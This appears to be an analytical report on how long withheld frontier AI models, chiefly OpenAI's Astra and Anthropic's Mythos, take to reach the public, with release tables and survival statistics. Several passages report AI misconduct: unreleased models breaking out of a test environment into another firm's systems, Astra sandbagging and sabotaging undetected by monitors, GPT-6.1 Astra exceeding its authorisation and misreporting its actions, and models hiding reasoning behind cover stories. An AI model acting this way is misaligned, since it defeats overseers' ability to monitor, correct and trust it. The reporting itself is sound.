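|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated attacks (CyScenarioBench) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
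| Rediscovering known software flaws | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

Opus 5.5 beats Mythos 5.1 on all three. Anthropic could not have kept the ability scarce by withholding one model, because the next ordinary model had it too. It now sells several models with filters and removes some filters for approved customers. By the start of December, almost eight months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic still did not sell the model's full hacking ability to people outside these programmes. In June, Axios was told that there was no clear timeline for wider access to Mythos 5, even for vetted users.

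### Astra's proofs and the pause

OpenAI first showed Astra at work on August 1, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An internal version of the model had produced new results on ten problems where there had been no progress on the main question for at least a decade. One result improved the known limits on how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions. Another disproved a conjecture by the French mathematician Alain Connes that certain algebraic structures called groups can be identified from related objects called von Neumann algebras. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and Astra then translated every argument into Lean.

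OpenAI said the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at the price of its existing Sol model, or about $200 a problem. (It called the ten a selection, and did not say how many problems Astra had failed to solve or what those attempts would have cost.) At a price close to that, running cost was not a serious obstacle to release. OpenAI called Astra its "next major model", so mathematicians could expect to use it before long.

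Six days later, on August 7, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which precautions a model needs. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

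The debate over GPT-2 was about who had the burden of proof. OpenAI restricted Astra when it only suspected that the model was at the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and monitored everything the model did with software tools. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra was at that level, and two days later it began releasing the model. The evidence of danger had grown stronger between August and September, so the decision to release must have depended on the safeguards.

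OpenAI had also slowed down because, in July, some of its other models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's computers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. A spokesperson told reporters that the pause and the extra safety work had delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*).

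Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that no leading laboratory had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking. OpenAI had written the rule in 2023, long before it had a model the rule would delay. This supports reading the delay as a precaution, but only to a limited extent, because OpenAI also interprets the rule and was rewriting the framework that August. In February, Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to pause, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. In mid-August it said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported.

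The delay also seems to have been short for Astra's successors. OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28, six days before customers began to get Astra. It began training the model that solved Navier–Stokes on the same date, so the paused run probably produced that model. If so, OpenAI was already training a significantly stronger model before the public had Astra, the model it had been careful about.

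### The safeguards that changed the decision

OpenAI said it had to control two risks before it could release Astra: that criminals might use the model to attack well-protected systems, and that the model might do something harmful that nobody had authorised.

| Safeguard | What OpenAI did | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Trained Astra to turn down more harmful hacking requests, and to be stricter with accounts flagged as high-risk | Misuse |
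| Classifiers | Scanned for hacking attempts, and followed high-risk users across conversations | Misuse |
| Restricted access | Limited the strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers, with more defenders to follow | Misuse |
| Alignment training | Changed the training data and the grading so that Astra would stay within its permissions | The model's own actions |
| Monitoring | Checked the model's reasoning and actions whenever it used tools, and stopped suspicious activity automatically | The model's own actions |
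| Isolation | Cut off risky training and testing from the internet and encrypted saved copies of the model | The model's own actions; theft |
| Test before internal use | Required models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them | The model's own actions |

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covered. Such precautions can therefore raise a model's running cost, and high running costs are one of the ordinary reasons for a late release.

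The strongest evidence that the alignment training had worked came from a test in which OpenAI gave models hacking exercises that were extremely hard or impossible to solve honestly. The models worked in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI had designed the test around the July incident and had concentrated its training on the same sort of behaviour, so Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of cheating more thoroughly than others. In a broader simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra drew about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol.

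Monitoring had become a weaker safeguard. The monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and OpenAI found that Astra could control this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol could and was less likely to include incriminating details. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because Astra broke fewer rules than its predecessor when nobody had told it to misbehave. The case for release therefore depended heavily on how well Astra behaved in tests, because OpenAI had become less able to detect misbehavior.

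On September 3, OpenAI released Astra first to organisations in a security programme called Daybreak Access. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get it "in the coming days". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the phased release to Anthropic's handling of Mythos, but Anthropic's partners had nine weeks before the public got a similar model, while OpenAI's partners had only days. That is little time to repair software, although OpenAI's filters were supposed to keep the most dangerous functions from everyone else for longer.

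OpenAI also made it easier than usual to connect the product with the demonstration. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model with helping to solve long-open mathematical problems and reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest part of FrontierMath. Customers still can't tell whether they have the same snapshot that found the ten proofs in July or earlier, but OpenAI used one name for the product and the model that found the proofs, which it had not done for its other mathematical results.

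### GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is a borderline case of a model that was announced but withheld, because OpenAI never publicly demonstrated it. Most people first heard of it on September 28, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled its planned October release. The company confirmed the report the same day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

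OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). It would go beyond a task without checking back for instructions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model's main advance was to have been in working without human help. This made the faults especially serious, because someone who leaves a model to work alone for hours has to rely on its account of what it did.

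The cancellation also shows how quickly good results on alignment tests can go out of date. In early September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet. By the end of the month, the next version had regressed in respecting the limits of a task, one of the qualities OpenAI had worked hardest to improve.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17. If OpenAI would otherwise have released GPT-6.1 in October, customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an upgrade. That delay was a small setback for OpenAI, though the company could not have known in September how soon a replacement would be ready. OpenAI may have built GPT-6.2 by correcting GPT-6.1 or may have trained it separately. Either way, OpenAI never released the cancelled GPT-6.1, and GPT-6.2 took its place in the product line.

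### Misuse by people and misbehaviour by the model

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of what users might do with it, and OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because of what the model might do by itself. Astra raised both concerns. The two dangers call for different remedies, so a reader who knows which one a developer is worried about can make a better guess about what will happen to the model.

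Vetting customers reduces misuse, because most of the danger comes from a small number of people. It does much less about a model that exceeds its instructions, since a well-intentioned bank could still find that the model had opened files it was told to leave alone. Splitting a model into public and restricted versions doesn't help with this problem either, for the same reason. A developer worried about misuse can therefore release the same model behind filters, as Anthropic did within weeks, while one worried about the model's behaviour has to retrain it, watch it constantly or replace it. One cancelled model is too little evidence to show which of those three options developers will usually choose.

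Competition should also affect the two decisions differently, shortening delays over misuse more than delays over behaviour, unless a company becomes desperate enough to release a model it distrusts. Once criminals can get an equally capable model elsewhere, withholding a model protects hardly anyone. But a model that deceives its users is a bad product no matter how many rivals it has, and customers lose less by going without it when its rivals are better.

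The danger of misuse is also easier for outsiders to check, as software maintainers and the AI Security Institute did with Mythos Preview. Honesty is harder to test because a model may behave well only in the situations testers thought of, and Astra could sometimes hide what it was doing when told to do so. Only a developer with full access to the model's reasoning and training can properly investigate this behaviour, and even OpenAI was losing some of that ability.

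Yet an announcement that a model behaves badly is in one respect easier to believe than a claim that it is too powerful to release, because it doesn't also praise the model. OpenAI's statement about GPT-6.1 admitted a defect in the company's own work, and came only after a newspaper had broken the story. Companies can still benefit from looking careful. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety organisation Fathom, argued in August that OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it had not paused. But a firm that only wanted attention would be unlikely to tell business customers that its next model was deceptive.

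Staff access also means different things in the two cases. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for weeks before announcing it. That is consistent with a fear that strangers would misuse the model, but would be hard to reconcile with a fear of the model itself, which can do damage inside the company as easily as outside. OpenAI accepted this in August, when it stopped some of its own researchers' work with Astra. Jain repeated in September that development had to be safe "no matter whether that’s in the company" or in customers' hands. By that standard, cancelling the public release of GPT-6.1 dealt with only part of the risk, and the rest depended on what OpenAI went on doing with the model internally.

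## How often release followed, and how long it took

Most models that developers announce early reach the public. Between February 2019 and August 2026, leading developers showed or described at least 20 models that the public could not yet use. By December 5, 2026, 14 of them had come out, under their own names or through a successor, after a median wait of about seven and a half months. The other six were still unreleased, each at least 20 months after its announcement.

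### How to count

The wait runs from the day a developer first shows or describes what the model can do to the day an ordinary customer in at least one country can use it without an invitation or a waiting list. For Astra, it began on August 1, 2026, when OpenAI published the model's ten mathematical results, not on August 7, when the company warned about hacking.

DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, counts as released only from September 28, 2022, when the company dropped its waiting list, because people who signed up before then could not know when their turn would come. The rule against waiting lists can look pedantic here, since the model already had more than 1.5 million users by that date, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022).

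Astra's release date is also unclear. OpenAI launched the model for selected organisations on September 3, and Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reported that Business and Pro customers were getting it a day later. According to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*, subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan still could not choose it in the ordinary chat window. Altman called the rollout "messy", and OpenAI compensated paying users for each day they waited. The table uses September 4.

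The table leaves out models that customers could try in some form within two weeks of the announcement. That excludes o1, which OpenAI offered as a preview the day it announced it, and Google's olympiad model, which reached subscribers in a weaker version after 11 days. The table also leaves out GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI never showed it, and the unnamed models behind OpenAI's other mathematical results of 2026, because nobody outside the company can date their release. It stops at the end of August 2026 so that every model has had at least three months to come out.

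The last column shows which of the six endings applies: (1) the same model, (2) a changed model under the same name, (3) a successor, (4) continued restriction, (5) no release ever, or (6) a case still open. Developers seldom say they have given up on a model, so five rows are marked "5 or 6". A plus sign means the wait had not ended by December 5, 2026.

| Model | First shown | Reason given | General availability | What came out | Days | Ending |
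|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Feb 14, 2019 | Misuse | Nov 5, 2019 | The full model | 264 | 1 |
| DALL·E (OpenAI) | Jan 5, 2021 | Misuse | Sep 28, 2022 | DALL·E 2 | 631 | 3 |
| Imagen (Google) | May 23, 2022 | Misuse and bias | Feb 1, 2024 | Imagen 2 | 619 | 3 |
| MusicLM (Google) | Jan 26, 2023 | Copying of existing music | By Feb 1, 2024 | MusicFX | 371 at most | 3 |
| GPT-4 image input (OpenAI) | Mar 14, 2023 | Preparation for wider use | Sep 25, 2023 | The same feature | 195 | 1 |
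| Voicebox (Meta) | Jun 16, 2023 | Misuse | None | Nothing general | 1,268+ | 5 or 6 |
| Sora (OpenAI) | Feb 15, 2024 | Safety work | Dec 9, 2024 | Sora Turbo | 298 | 2 |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | Mar 29, 2024 | Misuse | None | Voice copying for selected customers | 981+ | 4 |
| GPT-4o voice (OpenAI) | May 13, 2024 | Infrastructure, usability, safety | Sep 24, 2024 | Conversation in preset voices | 134 | 1 |
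| GPT-4o image generation (OpenAI) | May 13, 2024 | Infrastructure, usability, safety | Mar 25, 2025 | The same feature | 316 | 1 |
| VALL-E 2 (Microsoft) | Jun 8, 2024 | Misuse; research only | None | Nothing | 910+ | 5 or 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Opus (Anthropic) | Jun 20, 2024 | None | May 22, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 336 | 3 |
| Movie Gen (Meta) | Oct 4, 2024 | Cost and speed | None | A limited editing tool | 792+ | 5 or 6 |
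| o3 (OpenAI) | Dec 20, 2024 | Safety testing | Apr 16, 2025 | A cheaper, weaker o3 | 117 | 2 |
| Creative-writing model (OpenAI) | Mar 11, 2025 | None | None | Nothing identifiable | 634+ | 5 or 6 |
| Open-weight model (OpenAI) | Mar 31, 2025 | More research, then safety tests | Aug 5, 2025 | gpt-oss | 127 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | Apr 5, 2025 | Still in training | None | Nothing | 609+ | 5 or 6 |
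| Olympiad model (OpenAI) | Jul 19, 2025 | Experimental research model | Dec 11, 2025 | Probably GPT-5.2 | 145 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Apr 7, 2026 | Hacking | Jun 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 63 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Aug 1, 2026 | Hacking | Sep 4, 2026 | Astra, with hacking limits | 34 | 1 |

### Pictures, voices and unfinished models

The two longest completed waits were for image generators. OpenAI showed the first DALL·E in January 2021 and never released it. Its successor, DALL·E 2, went to 200 artists, researchers and trusted users in the spring of 2022, then to 1,000 more people a week, and then to a paid trial with over a million users, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). The waitlist ended 631 days after OpenAI showed the first DALL·E and 175 days after it announced DALL·E 2. Google's 2022 paper on Imagen cited misuse and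 social bias as reasons for not releasing the code or a public demonstration. Google added Imagen 2 to its Bard chatbot in February 2024, after people had been using rival image generators for well over a year.

Google's researchers worried that MusicLM, which turns a written description into music, might copy the music it was trained on. When they prompted it with passages from that music, about 1 per cent of the results roughly matched existing recordings. They wrote in their paper that they had no plans to release the model, but Google opened a waiting list for it in May 2023, less than four months later. Its successor, MusicFX, was open to the public in several countries by February 2024.

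Voice copying has gone differently. Meta said when it announced Voicebox that it would not publish the model or its code because of the risk of misuse. Microsoft's researchers reported that VALL-E 2 sounded as natural as human speakers on standard tests, and described it as purely a research project that the company had no plans to turn into a product. With Voice Engine, voice tools make up half of the six unreleased models. (Meta did later put a related system, Audiobox, on a website as a demonstration.)

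OpenAI held back parts of GPT-4 and GPT-4o after releasing the rest. In March 2023 it let only one partner, Be My Eyes, an app for blind people, use GPT-4's ability to interpret images. ChatGPT subscribers got the feature that September. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated spoken conversation and image generation in its *Hello GPT-4o* post, and said both needed more work on infrastructure, usability and safety. It promised the voice feature to some subscribers within weeks, then postponed it to improve how the model refused certain content and to prepare for millions of users. Image generation took another six months, and demand was so high that OpenAI briefly delayed it for free users.

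Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, wrote that Movie Gen, which made videos with matching sound, was still too expensive and too slow to become a product soon. In June 2025 Meta launched a tool inspired by Movie Gen that restyled short clips using preset instructions. The table doesn't count this tool as a release because users couldn't request whatever video they wanted.

Behemoth was still in training when Meta announced it with the smaller Llama 4 models. Meta's chart showed it beating several rivals at science and mathematics but left out Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People could already try Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it had scored higher than Behemoth on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough.

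Claude 3.5 Opus barely counts as an announced model. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it promised 3.5 Opus for "later this year" but published no scores for it. The next Opus model, Claude Opus 4, came out eleven months later. Without scores for 3.5 Opus, nobody can say whether Opus 4 matched it.

OpenAI's creative-writing model is even harder to trace. Altman posted one of its short stories on X in March 2025 and said he wasn't sure how or when OpenAI would release the model. OpenAI may have used the same training for GPT-5 or another later model without saying so.

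The outcome was much clearer for the company's open-weight model, which OpenAI released after two delays. OpenAI missed its first target of early summer 2025 because, Altman said, the researchers had done something unexpected that was worth waiting for. It then planned a mid-July launch, but Altman postponed it indefinitely to allow more safety tests, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. The OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* lists many of the more than a dozen news stories published about the delay within days. OpenAI published the weights 25 days after the second postponement.

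### Three meanings of release

The total of 14 includes releases of successors to the announced models. Only eight of the 20 models came out under the name or description the developer announced, and two of those, Sora and o3, had visibly changed. Without successors, the total is six to eight, depending on whether those two count as the same models.

The total is higher if a model counts as released once any company offers equal ability. Other companies were already selling voice copying when OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had already beaten one of Behemoth's advertised scores. By this definition, the public may have got the equivalent of every model except the creative-writing one, which nobody can judge from one story. But this total is a guess, because few outsiders have compared the withheld models with their public rivals.

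Under a third definition, release happens when the public can use the ability without the developer's safeguards. This definition matters most for dangerous abilities, since a filtered model doesn't give an attacker what the announcement described. The next table applies all three definitions to the five best-documented cases.

| Model | Same model | Equal ability | Equal ability without safeguards |
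|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 264 days | About 190, from students at Brown University | About 190 |
| Sora | 298, in a changed form | Unknown, since only early testers could compare | Unknown |
| o3 | 117, in a changed form | 356, or 349 from Google | The same, since filters don't affect the puzzles |
| Mythos Preview | Never | 63, outside the filtered subjects | Not from Anthropic after 242 days |
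| Astra | 34 | 34, for most uses | Not from OpenAI after 126 days |

The figure for Mythos Preview changes the most. The 63-day count also does not account for the export controls. If three days on sale is too short to count as a release, the wait was 85 days, until Fable 5 returned on July 1.

The lag between closed models and open-weight ones, whose filters users can remove, gives a rough idea of how long a developer's filters can keep an ability scarce. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on a combined measure of ability. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months. If Mythos Preview was typical, an open-weight model should have matched its hacking skill in October or early November 2026.

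It may not have been typical, since Anthropic described an unusually large jump. But Epoch AI also reported in October that GLM 5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The model started from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Working backwards from a fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, so this result falls short of what Anthropic described. The ability would still help a criminal.

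### Why the open cases belong in the count

The median wait in the 14 finished cases was 230 days, and 12 of them (86 per cent) ended within 400 days. These figures give a typical wait only if release is certain to follow, and nobody knows that when a model is announced.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends while some of the patients are still alive. They use a method called the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each patient for as long as the researchers could observe them. Applied to AI models, it multiplies together the share that stays unreleased at each release date:

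S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

S(t) is the estimated share of models still unreleased after t days. For each day up to t on which any model was released, d is the number released that day and n is the number still awaiting release just before that day.

Every model that hasn't come out has been waiting at least 400 days, so the early part of the calculation is simple. Twelve of the 20 models came out by day 371, which leaves 8, or 40 per cent, unreleased. Behemoth had been waiting for 609 days on December 5, 2026, so it drops out at that point without counting as a release. Seven models remained when Imagen's successor came out on day 619, which reduced the unreleased share to 40 × 6/7, or 34 per cent. Six remained when DALL·E's successor came out on day 631, which reduced it to 34 × 5/6, or about 29 per cent. No model has come out after a longer wait.

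With the open cases included, the estimated chance of release within 400 days falls from 86 per cent to 60, and the median wait rises from 230 days to 316. The method would also count a model that a developer showed last month as waiting for one month and then drop it from the calculation, which is fairer than ignoring it or treating it as a failure.

The estimate assumes that models still unreleased have the same prospects as others that waited as long. That is doubtful for VALL-E 2, whose developers said they had no plans to release it. Of the models in the table first shown in 2024 or later, all those released came out within 336 days, so a model still unreleased a year after its announcement may well never come out.

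### Stated danger and the length of the wait

Developers named a danger, such as misuse or the copying of other people's work, as the main reason for withholding ten of the 20 models. Seven of those ten were eventually released, as were seven of the other ten. Five of the models withheld over a danger came out within 400 days, compared with seven of the others, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

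The comparison also depends on how one classifies the mixed cases. OpenAI cited safety work among its reasons for the waits for o3, the open-weight model and both GPT-4o features. If those four are moved into the dangerous group, nine of its 14 models came out within 400 days, compared with three of the remaining six, and the dangerous models seem to have come out sooner.

The comparison therefore gives little support to the idea that precaution generally explains how long models take to be released. Precaution better explains how companies handle particular abilities. Three companies have kept voice copying restricted or unreleased, whatever happened to their other models. The two hacking cases had the shortest waits in the table, but only because their developers separated the dangerous ability from the rest.

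Waits have become much shorter over time.

| Year first shown | Models | Released | Shortest and longest wait among those released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2023 | 6 | 5 | 195 to 631 days |
| 2024 | 8 | 5 | 117 to 336 days |
| 2025–2026 | 6 | 4 | 34 to 145 days |

This trend counts against the view that the private lead is growing if the lead is measured in months, but not if it is measured in ability. The early models also came from research groups that often had no product to put them in, while companies in 2026 were announcing models they were about to sell.

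Even a short delay can be partly due to limited computing power. OpenAI attributed Astra's delay to concerns about hacking, but when customers complained about the uneven rollout, a spokesperson told Notebookcheck that Astra was a very large model and that capacity was also a constraint. Developers choose which reasons to give, and citing danger makes a company look more responsible than citing a chip shortage.

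### Who is missing from the table

OpenAI made 12 of the 20 models and eventually released ten of them. Other developers released four of the remaining eight, though Meta released none of its three. The overall release rate would be lower if the table gave more weight to research groups at Google, Meta and Microsoft, which published many papers on models they never offered to anyone. People remember famous models, and a model often becomes famous because its developer later releases it. Even if these 20 were a random sample, which they are not, the true chance of release within 400 days could be between about 39 and 78 per cent.

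GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* addresses a related question with a larger dataset, 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 per cent came to the European Union later than to the United States or not at all. The figure for Britain was 7 per cent. GovAI found 68 such delays and non-releases and tentatively attributed 56 of them to regulation, mostly data protection law. It attributed nine to other causes, including shortages of computing power and products that weren't ready.

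For the 20 models, the wait shown in the table usually ends at the American release, so Europeans sometimes waited longer. GovAI measures that extra wait, which has become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that a company had kept from Europe, though developers offered several models, including Mythos, only to selected organisations.

No comparable dataset measures how far companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, August 2025) argued that laboratories were increasingly hiding systems well ahead of the public ones, and gave OpenAI's olympiad model as an example. Delaney and Acharya knew about that model only because OpenAI had announced it, which makes it an odd example of a hidden system. It probably reached customers, in some form, less than four months after they wrote.

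The time outside testers get with a model before launch is another partial measure, because the model must exist by then. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the published figures with the help of an AI model and checked some by hand. Many developers never disclose how long testing took, so the collection may not represent the industry.

Developers occasionally reveal enough to work out the gap between a model's training and its release. In a January 2025 essay on the Chinese company DeepSeek, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released one version about seven months before the essay and an improved one about three months before it. The gap was therefore two to five months if Amodei meant the first version, and six to nine if he meant the second.

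Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before the announcement, and the public waited another 63 days for Fable 5, so the company had a 105-day lead over its customers. The release lag covers only those 63 days. OpenAI said its staff also had Astra "weeks before launch", but did not say how many. A model that its developer never announces has no release lag, however long the staff have been using it.

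## How to read the models still unreleased in December 2026

By December 5, 2026, a model at Anthropic had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a model at OpenAI had produced hundreds of mathematical papers, and models at both companies had exposed weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. As far as outsiders can tell, ordinary customers could not use any of them. Neither company has named the models, so there could be two to four of them.

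### The open cases

Anthropic's model may have first appeared in public on August 10. The company's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an employee asked an "unreleased research version of Claude" to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) govern how the prime numbers are spread out, and Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. Claude failed to prove this, but it proved that at least 67.2 per cent of those zeros lie on the line, up from 41.6 per cent. The work took about 60 subagents, a day and a half and 31 million tokens of output, according to Axios' *AI is changing math*. At the $40 per million tokens that Anthropic now charges for Mythos 5.2, that output would cost about $1,240.

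Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Just over three months later, its mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude had one. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported on November 20 that Alpöge had published millions of lines of Lean code but no written paper, and that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Probably nobody will read it all, so the machine check matters more here than in any earlier case.

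The November model may or may not be the one from August. If it is, the public had been waiting 117 days by December 5. If it is a different model, the wait for it had barely begun, and the August model's skill may already have reached customers in one of Anthropic's autumn releases.

OpenAI has disclosed more about the mathematics model that solved Navier–Stokes. 第一财经's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026) describes a September chart from the company, in which the model's best success rate on a selected set of open problems was nearly 48 per cent, almost three times Astra's. On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they form 372 families of results and that OpenAI this time disclosed how many problems it had tried, about 4,000. The success rate was therefore about 9 per cent if each family answers one problem, or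 18 per cent if each manuscript does. Both rates are far below 48 per cent, probably because OpenAI selected the problems in the chart, though the model may also have had more computing power for them.

OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was "working to responsibly release the model that produced these results", but gave no date. A week after GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, Mills still described the mathematics model as unreleased. This counts against the possibility that Astra is that model, and the case is probably still unresolved.

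The cryptography case is the newest. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models". The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a code fix won't remove them, and organisations have to move to different cryptographic methods. Both companies recommend the post-quantum standards, which don't share the flaws. The US standards agency NIST adopted these standards to withstand future quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms and kept their research methods and the exact dates of discovery secret.

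### How the cases compare with earlier ones

| Open case | What outsiders can check | Likely obstacle | Public release plan | Closest earlier episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research version of Claude | Lean proofs from August and November | Unclear | None | OpenAI's olympiad model |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | 722 papers, many with Lean proofs, and the number of problems tried | Possibly the model's own conduct | Yes, with no date | Astra in August 2026 |
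| Cryptography models | Very little | Misuse | None | Mythos Preview |

Readers can assess the mathematical results with little trust in either company. OpenAI warned that some of the papers without Lean versions might contain mistakes, but readers can see which papers lack a Lean version.

The public has to take the cryptographic findings mostly on trust, although governments have supported them. The US government referred to the discoveries on December 2 when it urged a faster move to the new standards. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. If the companies published hashes of their findings, as Anthropic did with the flaws Mythos Preview found, they could later prove what they had known in December.

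Mythos Preview is an imperfect guide to how the companies might release such a model. Anthropic could put filters around hacking because most customers never need to attack a computer. But the same skill that makes a model good at number theory may make it good at breaking cryptography, and a filter would have to distinguish a harmless question about prime numbers from one step of an attack. Blocking the whole subject would also stop legitimate work, including the kind the companies do themselves. Anthropic, for example, has published papers on lattice cryptography, which underlies some of the new standards. The companies say those papers are unrelated to the weaknesses.

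### What employees told Axios

On November 24, Mills reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest models. Mills's sources described models that had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

The sources' main technical worries concerned training and monitoring. More capable models find more ways to cheat on the tests that reinforcement learning rewards them for passing. The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their written reasoning or produced a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Delaying a release so that defenders can repair their software, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, doesn't make either problem easier to solve.

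Employees who talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues, and "many" could mean a small minority at companies of this size. But senior people had expressed similar concerns under their own names. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". 第一财经 reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the same month for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown until laboratories agreed on common safety standards. OpenAI had also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's behavior, so it had acted on such doubts at least once.

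An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither spokesperson disputed that the companies had far stronger models than the public did.

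The employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would deny them to criminals and make them harder for competitors to imitate. But the models behind the July break-in at Hugging Face were unreleased, as Mills notes, so a ban on selling them would not have prevented it.

Keeping models internal also means that only some researchers can use them. In late September, an independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had been consulting warned of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field", according to Constantin. The group asked laboratories to stop testing hard mathematical problems on private models, and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. A week later OpenAI published its 722 papers. It followed some of the advice on disclosure but defended the private testing, saying it helped the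 company build better tools for scientists.

### The case for release within months

By December 5, OpenAI's mathematics model had been publicly known for 88 days. The models that developers announced in 2025 and 2026 and later released took 34 to 145 days to come out, so a release in early 2027 would be only slightly late by that standard.

The model also seems affordable, since OpenAI put the average cost of a result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. In its August post on Astra's ten results, OpenAI said it was giving 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. It could give some of them access to the model before everyone else, as Anthropic did with security teams.

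Competition is a stronger reason to expect a release. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks public models on a combined score. In mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (60 points) and Claude Opus 5.5 (59) close behind. GPT-6.2 Astra had gained five points on GPT-6 Astra in less than three months, and OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. When the leaders are this close, a company that keeps its best model private for a year could fall behind several competitors. Investors add to the pressure, as Anthropic is already publicly traded and OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June.

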